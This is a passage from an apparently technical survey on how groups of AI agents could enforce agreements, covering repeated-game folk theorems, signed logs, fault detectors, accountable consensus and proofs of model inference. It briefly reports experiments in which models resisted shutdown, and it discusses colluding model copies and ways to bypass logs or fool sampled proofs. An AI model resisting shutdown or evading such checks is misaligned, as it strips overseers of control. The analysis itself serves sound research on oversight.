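At δ = 0.9, an agent responds to 5.7% of bad signals. If both agents start in the careful state, each averages 0.995, and the first punishment set off by a false signal comes after about 870 rounds. Because β can't exceed 1, the agents need δ ≥ 0.34, only slightly more than they would need with perfect signals. Neither agent ever has to decide whether the other deviated. Agent 1 doesn't know which state agent 2 is in, but it doesn't need to, because both of its actions are equally good in either state.

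Ely and Välimäki (1999) used such strategies to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma. Patient players whose private signals are accurate enough can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, even if their signals are independent.

In most games, belief-free equilibria fall short of a folk theorem even when the noise vanishes, as Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) show in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. In their description, a player in the careful state can only fine its partner, and a player in the careless state can only give it a bonus. To make its partner indifferent between several actions using only fines, a player must lower the payoff from every action to that of the worst one. This does no harm in the reviewers' case, because carefulness against a careful partner gives 1 and carelessness gives 1.5, so the lower payoff is the cooperative payoff itself.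 But in a game where the action that punishes one's partner also gives a poor payoff while the partner is cooperating, the fines would have to lower every payoff to that level.

### What exact indifference depends on

Indifference is a weak reason to cooperate. Agent 1 could be careless in every round and still average 0.995 against agent 2's machine, at agent 2's expense. The equilibrium requires only that agent 1 can't gain by doing this.

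The probability β also has to match the discount factor exactly. Suppose both machines use 5.7%, the right value for δ = 0.9, but agent 1's true discount factor is 0.91. The threat is slightly too strong, so agent 1 prefers to be careful in every round, even when it should punish agent 2, and agent 2 therefore faces no threat of punishment. If agent 1's discount factor is 0.89, the threat is slightly too weak and agent 1 is always careless.

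*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies equilibria in which the same strategy must be optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor δ. Most of the folk theorem still holds under this requirement when players see one another's actions. Grim trigger, for instance, works at any δ above a threshold. When signals are private and independent, permanent defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that meets the requirement. Players then respond to their signals only if they are indifferent between responses, and that indifference depends on the exact value of δ.

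How much this matters depends on how closely agents optimise. In the example with δ = 0.91, agent 1 loses only about 0.04 for each round it punishes as prescribed, so an agent that tolerates small losses might follow the strategy anyway. The result also assumes independent signals. If agents can exchange reports and their signals are related, the equilibria of McLean, Obara and Postlewaite give each agent a strict incentive. But agents owned by different companies may expect the relationship to last for different lengths of time, so they shouldn't rely on a punishment probability computed to the third decimal place.

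### Sugaya's folk theorem

Sugaya extended indifference to general games by applying it only at long intervals. The theorem published in 2022 covers two players, and a 2011 working paper states it for any number. Neither version requires messages or a shared random signal, which matters in cases such as cartels, where the law forbids members to communicate.

The players divide time into long *review phases*. In each phase, a player can use a generous strategy or a harsh one. At the start of the phase, both are optimal for that player, whatever anyone has seen. The choice affects only the next player in a fixed circle. With four agents, agent 1 controls agent 2's payoff, agent 2 controls agent 3's, and so on around to agent 4, which controls agent 1's. If agent 2's signals during a phase suggest that agent 3 did less than it should, agent 2 becomes more likely to choose the harsh strategy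 in the next phase. Agents 1 and 4 don't have to notice anything, agree with agent 2, or even know that a punishment is under way.

Long phases reduce the losses from punishment, much as delayed reports do. Suppose the reviewers' signals are right only 80% of the time. Punishing each bad signal separately would require a penalty of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and a careful agent 1 would lose an average of 0.167 per round. Instead, agent 2 can count good signals over T rounds and deduct 0.83 for each good signal short of 0.82T. A careful agent 1 expects 0.8T good signals, so it loses only about 0.017 per round.

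As with delayed reports, the danger is that late in the phase, agent 1 will infer from related signals that it has probably reached the target, and will stop being careful. Agent 2 could then infer from this carelessness what agent 1 had seen, agent 1 could learn something from agent 2's reaction, and so on without end.

Sugaya stops this chain in several steps:

1. The phase consists of several review rounds of T periods each, and players keep to one action within a round.
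2. After each round, agent 2 tells agent 1 whether the target has been reached, through a channel that is slightly unreliable.
3. Agent 1 usually ignores the message, because its own evidence from T periods is even more reliable than the channel. It obeys only after unusual signals, or occasionally at random.
4. If agent 2 later behaves in a way that agent 1 didn't expect, agent 1 blames an error in the channel and doesn't revise its view of the evidence.
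5. When a message to agent 1 does go wrong, agent 2 almost certainly receives a sign of it, and makes agent 1 indifferent for the rest of the phase. Agent 1 therefore loses almost nothing by having obeyed a false message.

At the start of a phase, the players also tell one another which strategies they have chosen, and at the end they report what they saw. These messages allow small adjustments to later payoffs that can make everyone's play exactly optimal. A player reports truthfully because the penalty grows with the square of the gap between its report and what its controller observed.

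In the final version of the proof, the players send all these messages through their actions. For example, Agent 1 might review carefully for a long stretch to mean "generous" and carelessly to mean "harsh". Agent 2 infers the message from its own noisy signals, so not even the content of a message becomes common knowledge.

### No common knowledge is not the same as no information

The theorem has three conditions. First, the group must be able to vary each player's payoff separately, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem. Second, each player's signal must have at least twice as many possible values as there are actions across all players. That is 16 values for four agents with two actions each and 8 for two reviewers, although the proof needs only 6 for the reviewers. Third, the signal probabilities must be *generic*, meaning that the theorem holds for almost all combinations of probabilities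 but may fail for exceptional ones.

The last two conditions supply the evidence that common knowledge would otherwise have to provide. If signals take many values and their probabilities are not specially arranged, deviations by different agents almost always shift those probabilities in different ways. Agent 2 therefore has statistical evidence about agent 3 in particular, even if no other agent knows what that evidence shows. Sugaya's theorem does not require agents to share a view of who deviated, but some agent must still have information that distinguishes one agent's behaviour from another's.

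In the server reserve example, nobody learns who deviated, so joint rationality rules out some agreements at every discount factor δ, however the agents conceal or encode what they know. Sugaya's theorem also doesn't cover the computing pool's partial logs, because each entry takes only two values, but contagion can still enforce the pool's quotas.

The theorem requires only slight differences in the evidence, but using them takes time. In the reviewers' example, the review length T must be about 1,600 to keep the chance that a careful agent passes the target near 2%. The proof sets T = 1/√(1 − δ), so δ must be about 0.9999996. A different construction might work with a lower δ, but the theorem guarantees only that some δ below 1 is high enough.

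People who meet once a month cannot be this patient. Software agents that interact every second could come closer, because for them this δ corresponds to weighing payoffs over a horizon of about 30 days. Faster interaction helps only if each one-second round still produces as good a signal as a slower round would.

### How much information a large group needs

In large groups the evidence about each individual may be too weak for any of these methods. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure its weakness with *differential privacy*, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people whose data appear in a database. Signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if a change in one player's action changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus γ. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1,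 the threat of future punishment can then offset a gain from deviating of at most roughly

(δ/(1 − δ)) × (ε + γ).

Suppose the operator of a large pool publishes the number of violations after adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1,000. No agent can then change the probability of any reading by more than about 0.1%, so ε = 0.001 and γ = 0. At δ = 0.99, punishment can offset a gain of at most 0.1, but an agent gains about 1/3 on this scale by exceeding its quota. The noise protects the privacy of the operator's customers, but it also prevents them from enforcing quotas with the published figures unless they are much more patient. Pai and colleagues prove that, under either public or private monitoring, players come close to an equilibrium of the stage game in every round if δ is fixed and signals are sufficiently private.

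That result leaves open what happens if patience grows along with the group. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky compare the discount rate, 1 − δ, with the amount of information per agent, C/N. C is the *channel capacity* of the monitoring, the most that one round's signal can reveal about what the agents actually did. If each agent makes independent mistakes and

(1 − δ)N/C

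is large, cooperation is impossible. A meter with 100 possible readings has a capacity of at most log 100 ≈ 4.6, however many agents it covers. With 100,000 agents and δ = 0.999, the ratio is at least 22. Arguments like those of Pai and colleagues would use (1 − δ)² in place of 1 − δ, which gives about 0.02 and settles nothing. The newer bound is tighter because it adds up incentives over the whole game, although it limits only average behaviour and not what happens in a particular round.

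The bound holds however the signals are distributed, even if a mediator collects them all and privately tells each agent what to do. Monitoring agents separately, as an online marketplace does when it rates each seller, does help. Capacity then grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the size of the group no longer matters. The ring has this property too, since every additional agent brings its own observations of its neighbours.

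Separate records help little if the group punishes everyone together. Suppose again that agents accidentally exceed their quotas in 5% of rounds, and that the group permanently abandons the quotas once the number of violations in a single round reaches a threshold. With 100 agents, the best threshold is 10 violations, and deterrence requires δ ≥ 0.996, which means 1/(1 − δ) must be at least about 240. With 1,000 agents, the best threshold is 100 violations, and 1/(1 − δ) must be at least about 600 billion.

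If the log records which agents exceeded their quotas, the group can instead exclude each of them for two rounds. This punishment deters deliberate violations when δ is at least about 0.78, whether the group has 1,000 agents or a million.

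## Records that prove a deviation to those who did not see it

A log that names violators lets even a very large group punish only those agents, but someone has to write the log and the others need a reason to believe it. With the four partial logs, even if agent 2 truthfully reports that agent 3 exceeded its quota, agents 1 and 4 have no evidence beyond that report.

*Transferable evidence* is a record that proves a deviation to agents who did not witness it. Digital signatures are the usual way to produce it. Each agent signs its messages with a private key that only it knows, and anyone can check the signatures with the agent's public key.

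Suppose the quota is ten jobs per round, and the pool accepts a job only if the request carries a round number, a job number and the sender's signature. Agent 3's requests pass through agent 2's machine. If agent 3 submits twelve jobs in round 10, agent 2 holds twelve requests that only agent 3 could have signed. Agents 1 and 4 can check the signatures and count the requests, so they don't have to trust agent 2. A report signed only by agent 2, saying that agent 3 had submitted twelve jobs, would prove only that agent 2 made the accusation.

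Two agents can also authenticate messages with a shared secret key, but then either of them could have written any message authenticated with that key. Agent 2 would know that the requests came from agent 3, but it couldn't prove this to agent 1.

Signed actions change some of the earlier results. In the ring of four, witnesses that can pass on proof don't need the slow safeguards that Benso's protocol uses against lies, so the threshold for δ falls from 0.855 to 0.577. In Renault and Tomala's example of two agents that see only each other, agent 3 couldn't tell a true accusation from a false one. If drawing on the reserve required a signature, agent 2 could prove to agent 3 that agent 1 had drawn, and the group could enforce agreements that give the pair as little as 0, rather than at least 2.

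A witness still has to come forward. If agent 2 keeps the twelve requests to itself, agents 1 and 4 learn nothing.

### How PeerReview exposes a faulty machine

Computer scientists call a machine in a network a *node*, and call it *faulty* if it departs from its protocol, maliciously or by accident. An ideal fault detector would have *completeness*, meaning that all honest nodes expose every faulty node, and *accuracy*, meaning that honest nodes never expose one another.

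Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a general detector that comes close to this ideal. It works as follows:

1. Every node logs each message it sends or receives. Entry k gets a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash: hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)). Here s is the entry's sequence number, t its type and c its content, and ‖ means that the items are joined together. Changing any earlier entry would change hₖ.
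2. The sender of a message includes its signed current hash, and the receiver replies with its own. Each can then prove that the other logged the exchange.
3. Every node has a few other nodes as *witnesses*. They collect the hashes it has signed, request its log, and check that all the hashes belong to a single chain.
4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the node's program. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the log itself proves the fault.
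5. If a node doesn't answer a request, its witnesses pass the request on, and the other nodes suspect it until it answers.

The third step catches deviations that no single observer could notice. Suppose agent 3 can submit jobs through agent 2 or agent 4, and sends six through each. Neither sees it exceed the limit of ten, so agent 3 might keep two logs and show each agent only the log of the six jobs that agent handled. But agent 3 has signed hashes from both logs, and it can't produce a single chain that contains them all.

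In PeerReview, a node is *exposed* when another node has proof against it, and the proof remains valid forever. A node is only *suspected* while it leaves a message or request unanswered, and it can clear itself by answering. PeerReview never exposes an honest node or leaves one suspected forever. Its completeness guarantee covers only faults that affect an honest node, and it may identify an accomplice that passed on the effects of a fault instead of the node that started it.

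Suspicion can be enough to deter deviation. In one experiment, Haeberlen and colleagues streamed video to 100 clients that were supposed to forward it to one another. A client that refused to forward anything soon stopped receiving the video. Another, which forwarded only when its witnesses challenged it, still received most of the video but had to send more data than if it had cooperated.

These guarantees hold only if the program is deterministic and either the node or at least one of its witnesses is honest. In a network of 1,000 nodes of which a tenth may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses to be certain of meeting the honesty condition. By the paper's formula, nine are enough if the group accepts a one-in-a-million chance that some node has only faulty witnesses. With five witnesses per node, traffic in an email system rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and with two per node,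 a file server's throughput fell to about a third of its original level.

### Provable and unprovable faults

*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) shows which faults a detector can handle when its only evidence is signed messages and nobody knows how long a message may take to arrive.

In a version of their main example, agents 1 and 2 each send agent 3 a number from 1 to 10, and agent 3 sends the total to agent 4. If agent 4 receives 23, which is more than the maximum possible total of 20, it knows that at least one of the other three is faulty, but not which. The group can reduce this suspect set by requiring agent 3 to attach the signed numbers it received. Agent 1 is at fault if one of them is an 18 signed by agent 1, while agent 3 is at fault if they are a 9 and a 6, since those don't add up to 23.

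They divide all faults into four classes:

| Class | What the honest agents can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The suspects sent messages that they could not all have sent honestly | Agent 3 signs twelve requests in a round |
| Omission | One of the suspects failed to send or acknowledge a message | Agent 3 ignores a request for its log |
| Ambiguous | Someone is faulty, but perhaps nobody in the suspect set | The total is 23, and the suspect set contains only agent 3 |
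| Non-observable | Nothing, because everything they saw is consistent with honest behaviour | Agent 3 sends agent 2 a forbidden message, and agent 2 hides it |

A detector can handle only commission and omission faults. Commission faults leave permanent proof. Omission faults don't, because a missing message may still arrive.

Omission faults also take more messages to detect. In a group of 20 with up to 10 faulty members, honest members may have to send 12 messages for each original message to detect commission faults, and 34 to detect omission faults as well. If they must also agree on whom they suspect, as they would before a joint punishment, the 34 rises to 361. The 12 stays the same, because anyone who receives the proof of a commission fault can check it.

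Suppose agent 3 says it sent agent 4 a usage report, and agent 4 says nothing arrived. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that outsiders can't distinguish a sender that withholds a message from a receiver that pretends not to have received it. If at most f agents are dishonest, up to f complaints could all be lies, so it takes complaints from at least f + 1 agents to identify a silent one. With one possible deviator among the four agents, a second complaint against agent 3, from another agent, would identify it as the deviator, provided that messages always arrive on time.

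On an unreliable network, f + 1 complaints are far too few to justify accusing a node. In a test where 2% of messages went missing, this threshold led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest nodes. Requiring complaints from a majority reduced that share to 0.002%.

### Naming the culprits when an agreement protocol fails

Agents that punish jointly have to agree on facts, such as the contents of a log. *Byzantine agreement* protocols let them do this even if some members lie. When messages can arrive late, these protocols work only if fewer than a third of the members are dishonest. If more are dishonest and honest members reach different decisions, accountable versions of the protocols let the honest members prove who caused the disagreement.

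For example, the four agents might vote on the next quota, with three signatures needed for a decision. Agents 2 and 3 sign "ten" with agent 1, and "twelve" with agent 4. Agents 1 and 4 each hold a valid decision, but when they compare them, they find that agents 2 and 3 signed both. In a group of four, comparing two conflicting decisions always exposes at least two agents who signed both, because any two sets of three agents share at least two members.

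Proof is harder to obtain if the contradictory decisions come from different rounds of voting, since an honest member may have a good reason to change its vote. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that the available proof then depends on what the members sign. They compared three versions of the HotStuff protocol, designed for 3t + 1 members of which up to t may be dishonest. All three are equally secure within that limit. If each vote states which earlier round it relies on, one honest member's records are enough to prove the guilt of t + 1 members. If each vote contains only a hash of the earlier result, the proof may require records from t + 1 honest members. If votes contain neither, the records can prove the guilt of at most one member.

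*Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) presents a protocol that identifies at least a third of all members as dishonest after any disagreement between honest members, however many are dishonest. No protocol can guarantee identifying more, because a third is enough to cause a disagreement and the other dishonest members can stay silent. No protocol can guarantee proof by a fixed time either, so the group may learn who was responsible only after it has acted on contradictory decisions.

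Dishonest members can also stall the vote by sending nothing. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) shows that a group can prove who was responsible if and only if fewer than half its members are dishonest and the network fails to deliver messages on time for less than half of any long period.

| What went wrong | Conditions | Members proved guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest members disagree, using Polygraph | Any number of dishonest members | At least n/3 |
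| Honest members disagree, using the older PBFT protocol with signatures | n = 3t + 1, at most 2t dishonest | At least t + 1 |
| The same, but with shared keys for some messages | n = 3t + 1, more than t dishonest | None |
| Honest members disagree, using any protocol for 2t + 1 members | Messages arrive within a known time | At most one |
| The group fails to decide in time | Lewis-Pye and colleagues' two conditions | Close to n/3 if messages are always on time, fewer otherwise |

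Most folk-theorem proofs handle one deviator at a time, while these protocols can expose a whole coalition. Civit, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a way to make any existing deterministic protocol accountable. Their method multiplies the protocol's communication by a factor that grows more slowly than the square of the group's size.

### What AI agents would have to sign

The records AI agents need to sign depend on their agreement. To enforce a quota, they need only signed requests, and nobody has to examine the model that decided to send them. Haeberlen and colleagues also note that auditors can check some logs directly against a set of rules, without replaying the program.

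An agreement about how an agent works requires more evidence. If agent 1 has promised to review code with a particular model, its signed statement that it did so proves little. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating it is supposed to reveal. The log would have to identify the model and its settings, and contain the output and the complete input, including any hidden instructions.

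Tool calls need two signatures, one from the agent on the request and one from the tool's operator on the result. Without the second, agent 3 could invent a tool result that justified exceeding its quota. Other agents should also sign the messages they send to agent 3, so that it can prove it acted on false information. But a signature shows only where an input came from, not whether it was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Others could discover the error only from a second source.

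Each key must also belong to an agent the group can punish. If agent 3 can return under a new key after the group excludes it, exclusion has no effect. PeerReview therefore assumes that each key comes with a certificate for a unique identity. The group could also charge newcomers an entry fee. In the pool, an agent gains 0.5 by exceeding its quota and could rejoin one round later, so the fee must be at least 0.5/δ, or 0.56 at δ = 0.9. Even then, separate keys don't guarantee separate decision-makers, since one model may operate many agents.

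### Replaying a model that gives different answers

PeerReview's replay requires that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, even when they always choose the most likely *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The order of additions inside the chip affects rounding, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt under these conditions gave 80 different outputs.

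*MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the number of requests processed together altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, depending on the model and task. If each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, an honest 300-token answer would differ from its replay in at least one token 78% of the time. If a witness treated every difference as proof of a deviation, most of the agents it exposed would be honest.

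Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how much the provider's tokens differ from the checker's. When both use the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The checker adds up how far each token is from the one it would have chosen. Within 300 tokens, this almost perfectly distinguishes the agreed model from a cheaper version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Smaller changes can take thousands of tokens to detect, and some remain hard to detect if the two sides use different chips.

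This kind of replay gives statistical evidence, so it can't satisfy PeerReview's accuracy condition. The group would need to treat failed audits like the noisy signals discussed earlier, unless all agents used the same hardware and software and their outputs were exactly repeatable.

A faster check compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and can detect 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But as Karvonen and colleagues explain, this check doesn't show that the model wrote the text. An agent could write any text, run the model on it and submit the resulting fingerprints.

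### Proofs that need no replay

Replay also requires the checker to have the model's weights, which companies often keep secret. One alternative is *attested execution*, in which a secure chip signs a statement of which program it ran. The group must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and Song notes that the method works only on certain chips.

Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems but take much longer to produce than the output itself. The agent publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's weights, and later attaches a proof that those weights produced its output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed more than 13 minutes to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves all the calculations for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. That is still 41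 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking the proof takes at least 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic to make exact proof possible. The changed model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proofs also gradually leak the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg describes an Anthropic system, FlashProve, that keeps the weights secret but by default checks only one token per proof.

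Other systems save time by checking a random sample of the calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds this way. Song's system leaves the model's ordinary arithmetic unchanged and rejected no honest calculation in 3.8 million checks. But under its default settings, an agent can skip just under half the calculations, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even with about half the default number of samples, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

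The agent must not be able to choose which of its calculations are checked. In an experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a cheating prover could draw a new sample of calculations every 12.5 milliseconds without rerunning the model. If one sample in a thousand missed the falsified part, the prover would find such a sample in about 12.5 seconds on average. The group can prevent this by choosing the sample at random after the agent has committed to its calculations, or by making the sample so large that one missing the falsified part would be too rare to find.

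The agents could also wait for a dispute before checking anything. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which two servers run the same calculation. If their answers differ, a referee can identify the correct one in a logarithmic number of rounds, as long as at least one server is honest. If each round halves the part of the calculation in dispute, a dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. The referee then has to check only the first step where the servers disagree.

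### What the log leaves out

Even a perfect proof covers only logged actions. Suppose agent 3 stays within its quota of ten jobs but gives two more to agent 2, which submits them as part of its own quota. All the signatures and counts are correct. Whether this is a deviation depends on the agreement's wording. Haeberlen and colleagues make the same point about a storage network whose members may offer as much space as they like. A member that offers none defeats the purpose of the network, but it hasn't broken any rule that a detector could check.

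Agent 3 might also bypass the log by entering the pool another way, such as through a human user's account. The operator can prevent this by making the pool reject every unsigned job. Closing off every route is harder if the agreement covers what the agents say to one another or do on the open internet, since two agents that break such a rule together have no reason to record it.

Other evidence can reveal that the log is incomplete. If the agents' signed requests add up to 40 jobs and an exact meter shows 43, someone has used an unlogged route. But the three extra jobs carry no signature, so all four agents are suspects again, and the group can enforce only what it could with the meter alone.

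## When the deviator may be a model behind many agents

A signature shows which key signed a request, but the agent holding that key may be one of a thousand copies of the same model. One company may have trained the model, another may have deployed the agent, and a customer may have given it instructions. Even with a perfect log, the other agents have to decide whether to punish that agent, the model behind it, one of the companies or the customer.

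### Whom a punishment can reach

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two ways of identifying an AI system. *Thin identity* ties its actions to a human who can be held responsible for them. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can change the system's own behavior. Thin identity is enough when the human could have prevented the harm, but often no human knew what the system was about to do.

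They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will deter them. The unit punished therefore has to match the unit that shares a goal.

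For AI agents there are at least five candidates:

| Unit | What a punishment can take away | When it fails to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Instance (one running copy) | Its running time | The instance has already finished, or another copy pursues the same goal |
| Account or key | Access and deposits | A new account costs less than the deviation earns |
| Model | Its use by anyone in the group | Its copies serve different users, most of whom did nothing wrong |
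| Provider | Revenue, and access for all its agents | A user's instructions caused the deviation, or the weights are public and no provider controls the copies |
| User | Money and access | The user could not have foreseen the deviation, or nobody can find the user |

Deleting an instance may be an especially weak threat. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which Palisade Research told models that the computer about to shut down held their only copy. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more often, which suggests that they are less averse to shutdown when other copies survive.

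*The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspen trunks. The right way to count individuals in such a grove depends on the purpose of the count. In enforcing an agreement, the purpose is deterrence, so the group needs to find whoever both chooses the strategy and loses from the punishment.

The law doesn't yet provide such a unit. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that legal duties bind persons, so an AI agent currently has no legal duties to break. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being prepared assume a single agent, while real systems combine agents from several companies.

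Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the *A-corp*, run by AI systems and owned by publicly identified humans. It would hold money and computing power, and act only through a digital certificate. A fine would reduce the resources that its AI systems need, whatever their goals, so they would have a reason to stop one another from incurring fines. The proposal relies on competition to eliminate A-corps whose members work against each other. Until that happens, a fine may still not affect the system that caused the harm.

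### Copies that deviate together

Most of the folk theorems described so far protect an agreement only against a single deviator. That is reasonable if agents decide independently, but copies of one model may respond alike to the same situation without communicating. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models have "strategic personalities" shaped by their provider's training, so even agents with unrelated users may deviate together.

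A group that can enforce an agreement against one deviating agent may be unable to enforce it against several that deviate together. In the scanning example, the group could deter an agent from skipping its scan if the owner named it, because the other two could withhold their hours of server time. But if agents 1 and 2 belong to one provider and both skip, they can give their hours to each other, and agent 3 has to give its hour to one of them. The pair gets 3 in total instead of the agreed 1.4, even though everyone knows who deviated.

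Copies also undermine rules that count witnesses. If a group of four relies on two complaints to identify a silent agent, two copies of one model could make both complaints against an innocent agent. If five witnesses each have an independent 10% chance of being faulty, all five are faulty in one case in 100,000, but if they all run the same model and it has a 10% chance of being faulty, all five are faulty in one case in ten. A group that relies on several witnesses should therefore choose them from different providers.

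Shared control can also make enforcement easier. In the computing pool, a provider that runs three of the four agents and cares about their total payoff gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 when any one of them complies, so it will have them all comply without any threat of punishment.

In a large pool with the same payoffs when everyone complies, a provider with a share s of the agents complies voluntarily if s is more than 1/2. Below that, grim trigger deters it when

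δ ≥ 1 − 1/(2(1 − s)).

The patience required is 1/2 for a tiny provider and 1/3 for one with a quarter of the agents. So thousands of agents split equally among four providers need no more patience than four single agents, as long as each provider weighs the payoffs of all its agents.

### Punishing an agent that nobody can name

Yoon (1999), in *A Folk Theorem under Anonymity*, studies groups of three or more identical players who see which actions the group took but not who took them. Each player also knows whether it deviated. If all the innocent players use the same punishing action, they can punish the deviator without identifying it.

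The deviator also has to cooperate with its own punishment. Suppose an agent has exceeded its quota in a pool with an exact meter. After the collective punishment ends, a public random signal tells the innocent agents to exceed their quotas in one round out of twenty, and only the deviator has to comply in those rounds. If it refuses, the meter shows that nobody complied and the collective punishment starts again. The innocent agents get an average payoff of 0.975 and the deviator gets 0.925, so an agent does better as a punisher than as a deviator.

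Yoon's strategies respond only when exactly one action deviates from the agreement. In a pool of ten agents with the same overall payoffs, if two copies of one model exceeded their quotas simultaneously, each would get 1.6 per round instead of 1, and the other agents would never react.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that innocent players can always punish as harshly when they all randomize with the same probabilities as when they act differently from each other. Suppose three players each choose one of two rooms, and a player gets 1 only if it is alone. Two players can hold a deviator to 0 by taking different rooms. If they don't know which player deviated, they can't arrange this, and if each tosses a coin instead, the deviator is alone a quarter of the time.

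*Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals* (Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini, 2007) solves this game in another way, for any odd number of players who learn only which room was fuller. Suppose three players are meant to stay in the left room, where all get 0. Player 1 always goes left, and players 2 and 3 each go right with a small probability. If the right room is ever fuller, all three repeat their latest choice forever.

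Player 2 might go right in the hope of being alone. If player 3 happens to go right in the same round, player 2 is stuck with one innocent player in each room and gets 0 wherever it goes. At δ = 0.99, a 3% chance of this is enough to deter a player that otherwise expects an average of 1/3. The method relies on each player remembering its own choice. With three players, strategies based only on the public announcement can achieve only averages of the one-round equilibria.

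Another option is to punish a whole community for what any member does. Deb (2020), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, shows that this can sustain cooperation among patient strangers who announce names that nobody can verify. A group of AI agents could likewise hold a provider responsible for every copy of its model, but only if the group knew which provider's model had deviated.

### Providers behind anonymous clients

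In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) model the players as *providers*, each of which instructs a large population of clients. The clients, who may be people or software agents, meet at random in many simultaneous copies of the same game. A provider's payoff is the total payoff of its clients.

Everyone knows each provider's share of the clients in each role. After every round, a provider sees the actions in its own clients' games, but not which providers guided the other participants. The formal model has infinitely many clients, so these observations reveal exactly how common each action was in the whole population.

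In a single round, shared guidance changes the possible outcomes only if some provider guides clients in more than one role. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each, two defectors get −4 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −5. A provider with 90% of the clients makes them cooperate, because they mostly meet one another. A provider with the other 10% makes its clients defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's −0.4, so the small provider needs some other reason to make its clients cooperate.

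Shaki and colleagues prove that in a repeated game, sufficiently patient providers can approximately sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. They do so in an *ε-equilibrium*, where no provider can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. The strategies must punish the provider that deviated, although the evidence concerns only anonymous clients.

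#### The heist

One example is a heist with a planner, a burglar and a driver. Investigators question all three, and each names one of the other two. If each is named once, all three go free with a payoff of 0. If two name the third, the third gets −2.1 and the two accusers get 1 each for their help.

Provider P guides 80% of the planners and 10% of each of the other two roles. Provider B does the same for burglars, and provider D for drivers. The three providers agree that planners will name burglars, burglars will name drivers and drivers will name planners, so everyone gets 0.

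To punish provider P, the other two providers tell all their burglars and drivers to name the planner. Shaki and colleagues calculate that both do so in at least 0.8² = 64% of games. Even if provider P's clients get the maximum of 1 in every other case, its payoff is at most

0.8 × (0.64 × −2.1 + 0.36 × 1) + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.5872.

This is worse than 0, so the threat can support the agreement. The bound is conservative because it uses 0.8², while providers B and D together guide 90% of both the burglars and the drivers. Using 0.9² lowers the bound to about −1.01.

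Now suppose 1% of burglars name the planner instead of the driver. The providers all see that someone deviated, but any of them could be responsible, because each guides at least 10% of the burglars. Only provider B could cause a shift of more than 10%, but a deviator can keep the shift smaller than that.

Motives don't identify the deviator either. Each diverted burglar gets a planner convicted, which benefits the burglar and the driver in that game. Diverting 1% of burglars would earn provider D about 0.016 and provider B about 0.009, while provider P would lose 0.006. Provider D would gain the most, but it doesn't guide most of the burglars.

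### Clearing providers with secret tests

The solution reviews one provider at a time:

1. The providers follow the agreed schedule in long blocks of rounds. One provider is in focus, and everyone knows which.
2. In each round, with a small probability p, the provider in focus makes a *test move* instead of following the schedule. It picks an action at random for each role and tells all its clients in that role to take it. No other provider knows when a test will come.
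3. At the end of the block, the providers check whether any action was ever more common than the provider in focus could have made it alone. Such an *excess deviation* proves that another provider deviated. It clears the provider in focus, and the review moves to the next one.
4. If there was no excess, they count the rounds that departed from the schedule. If these make up more than 3p of the block, this is a *frequency deviation*, which convicts the provider in focus. The others minmax it for a fixed number of rounds and then resume the review of the same provider.
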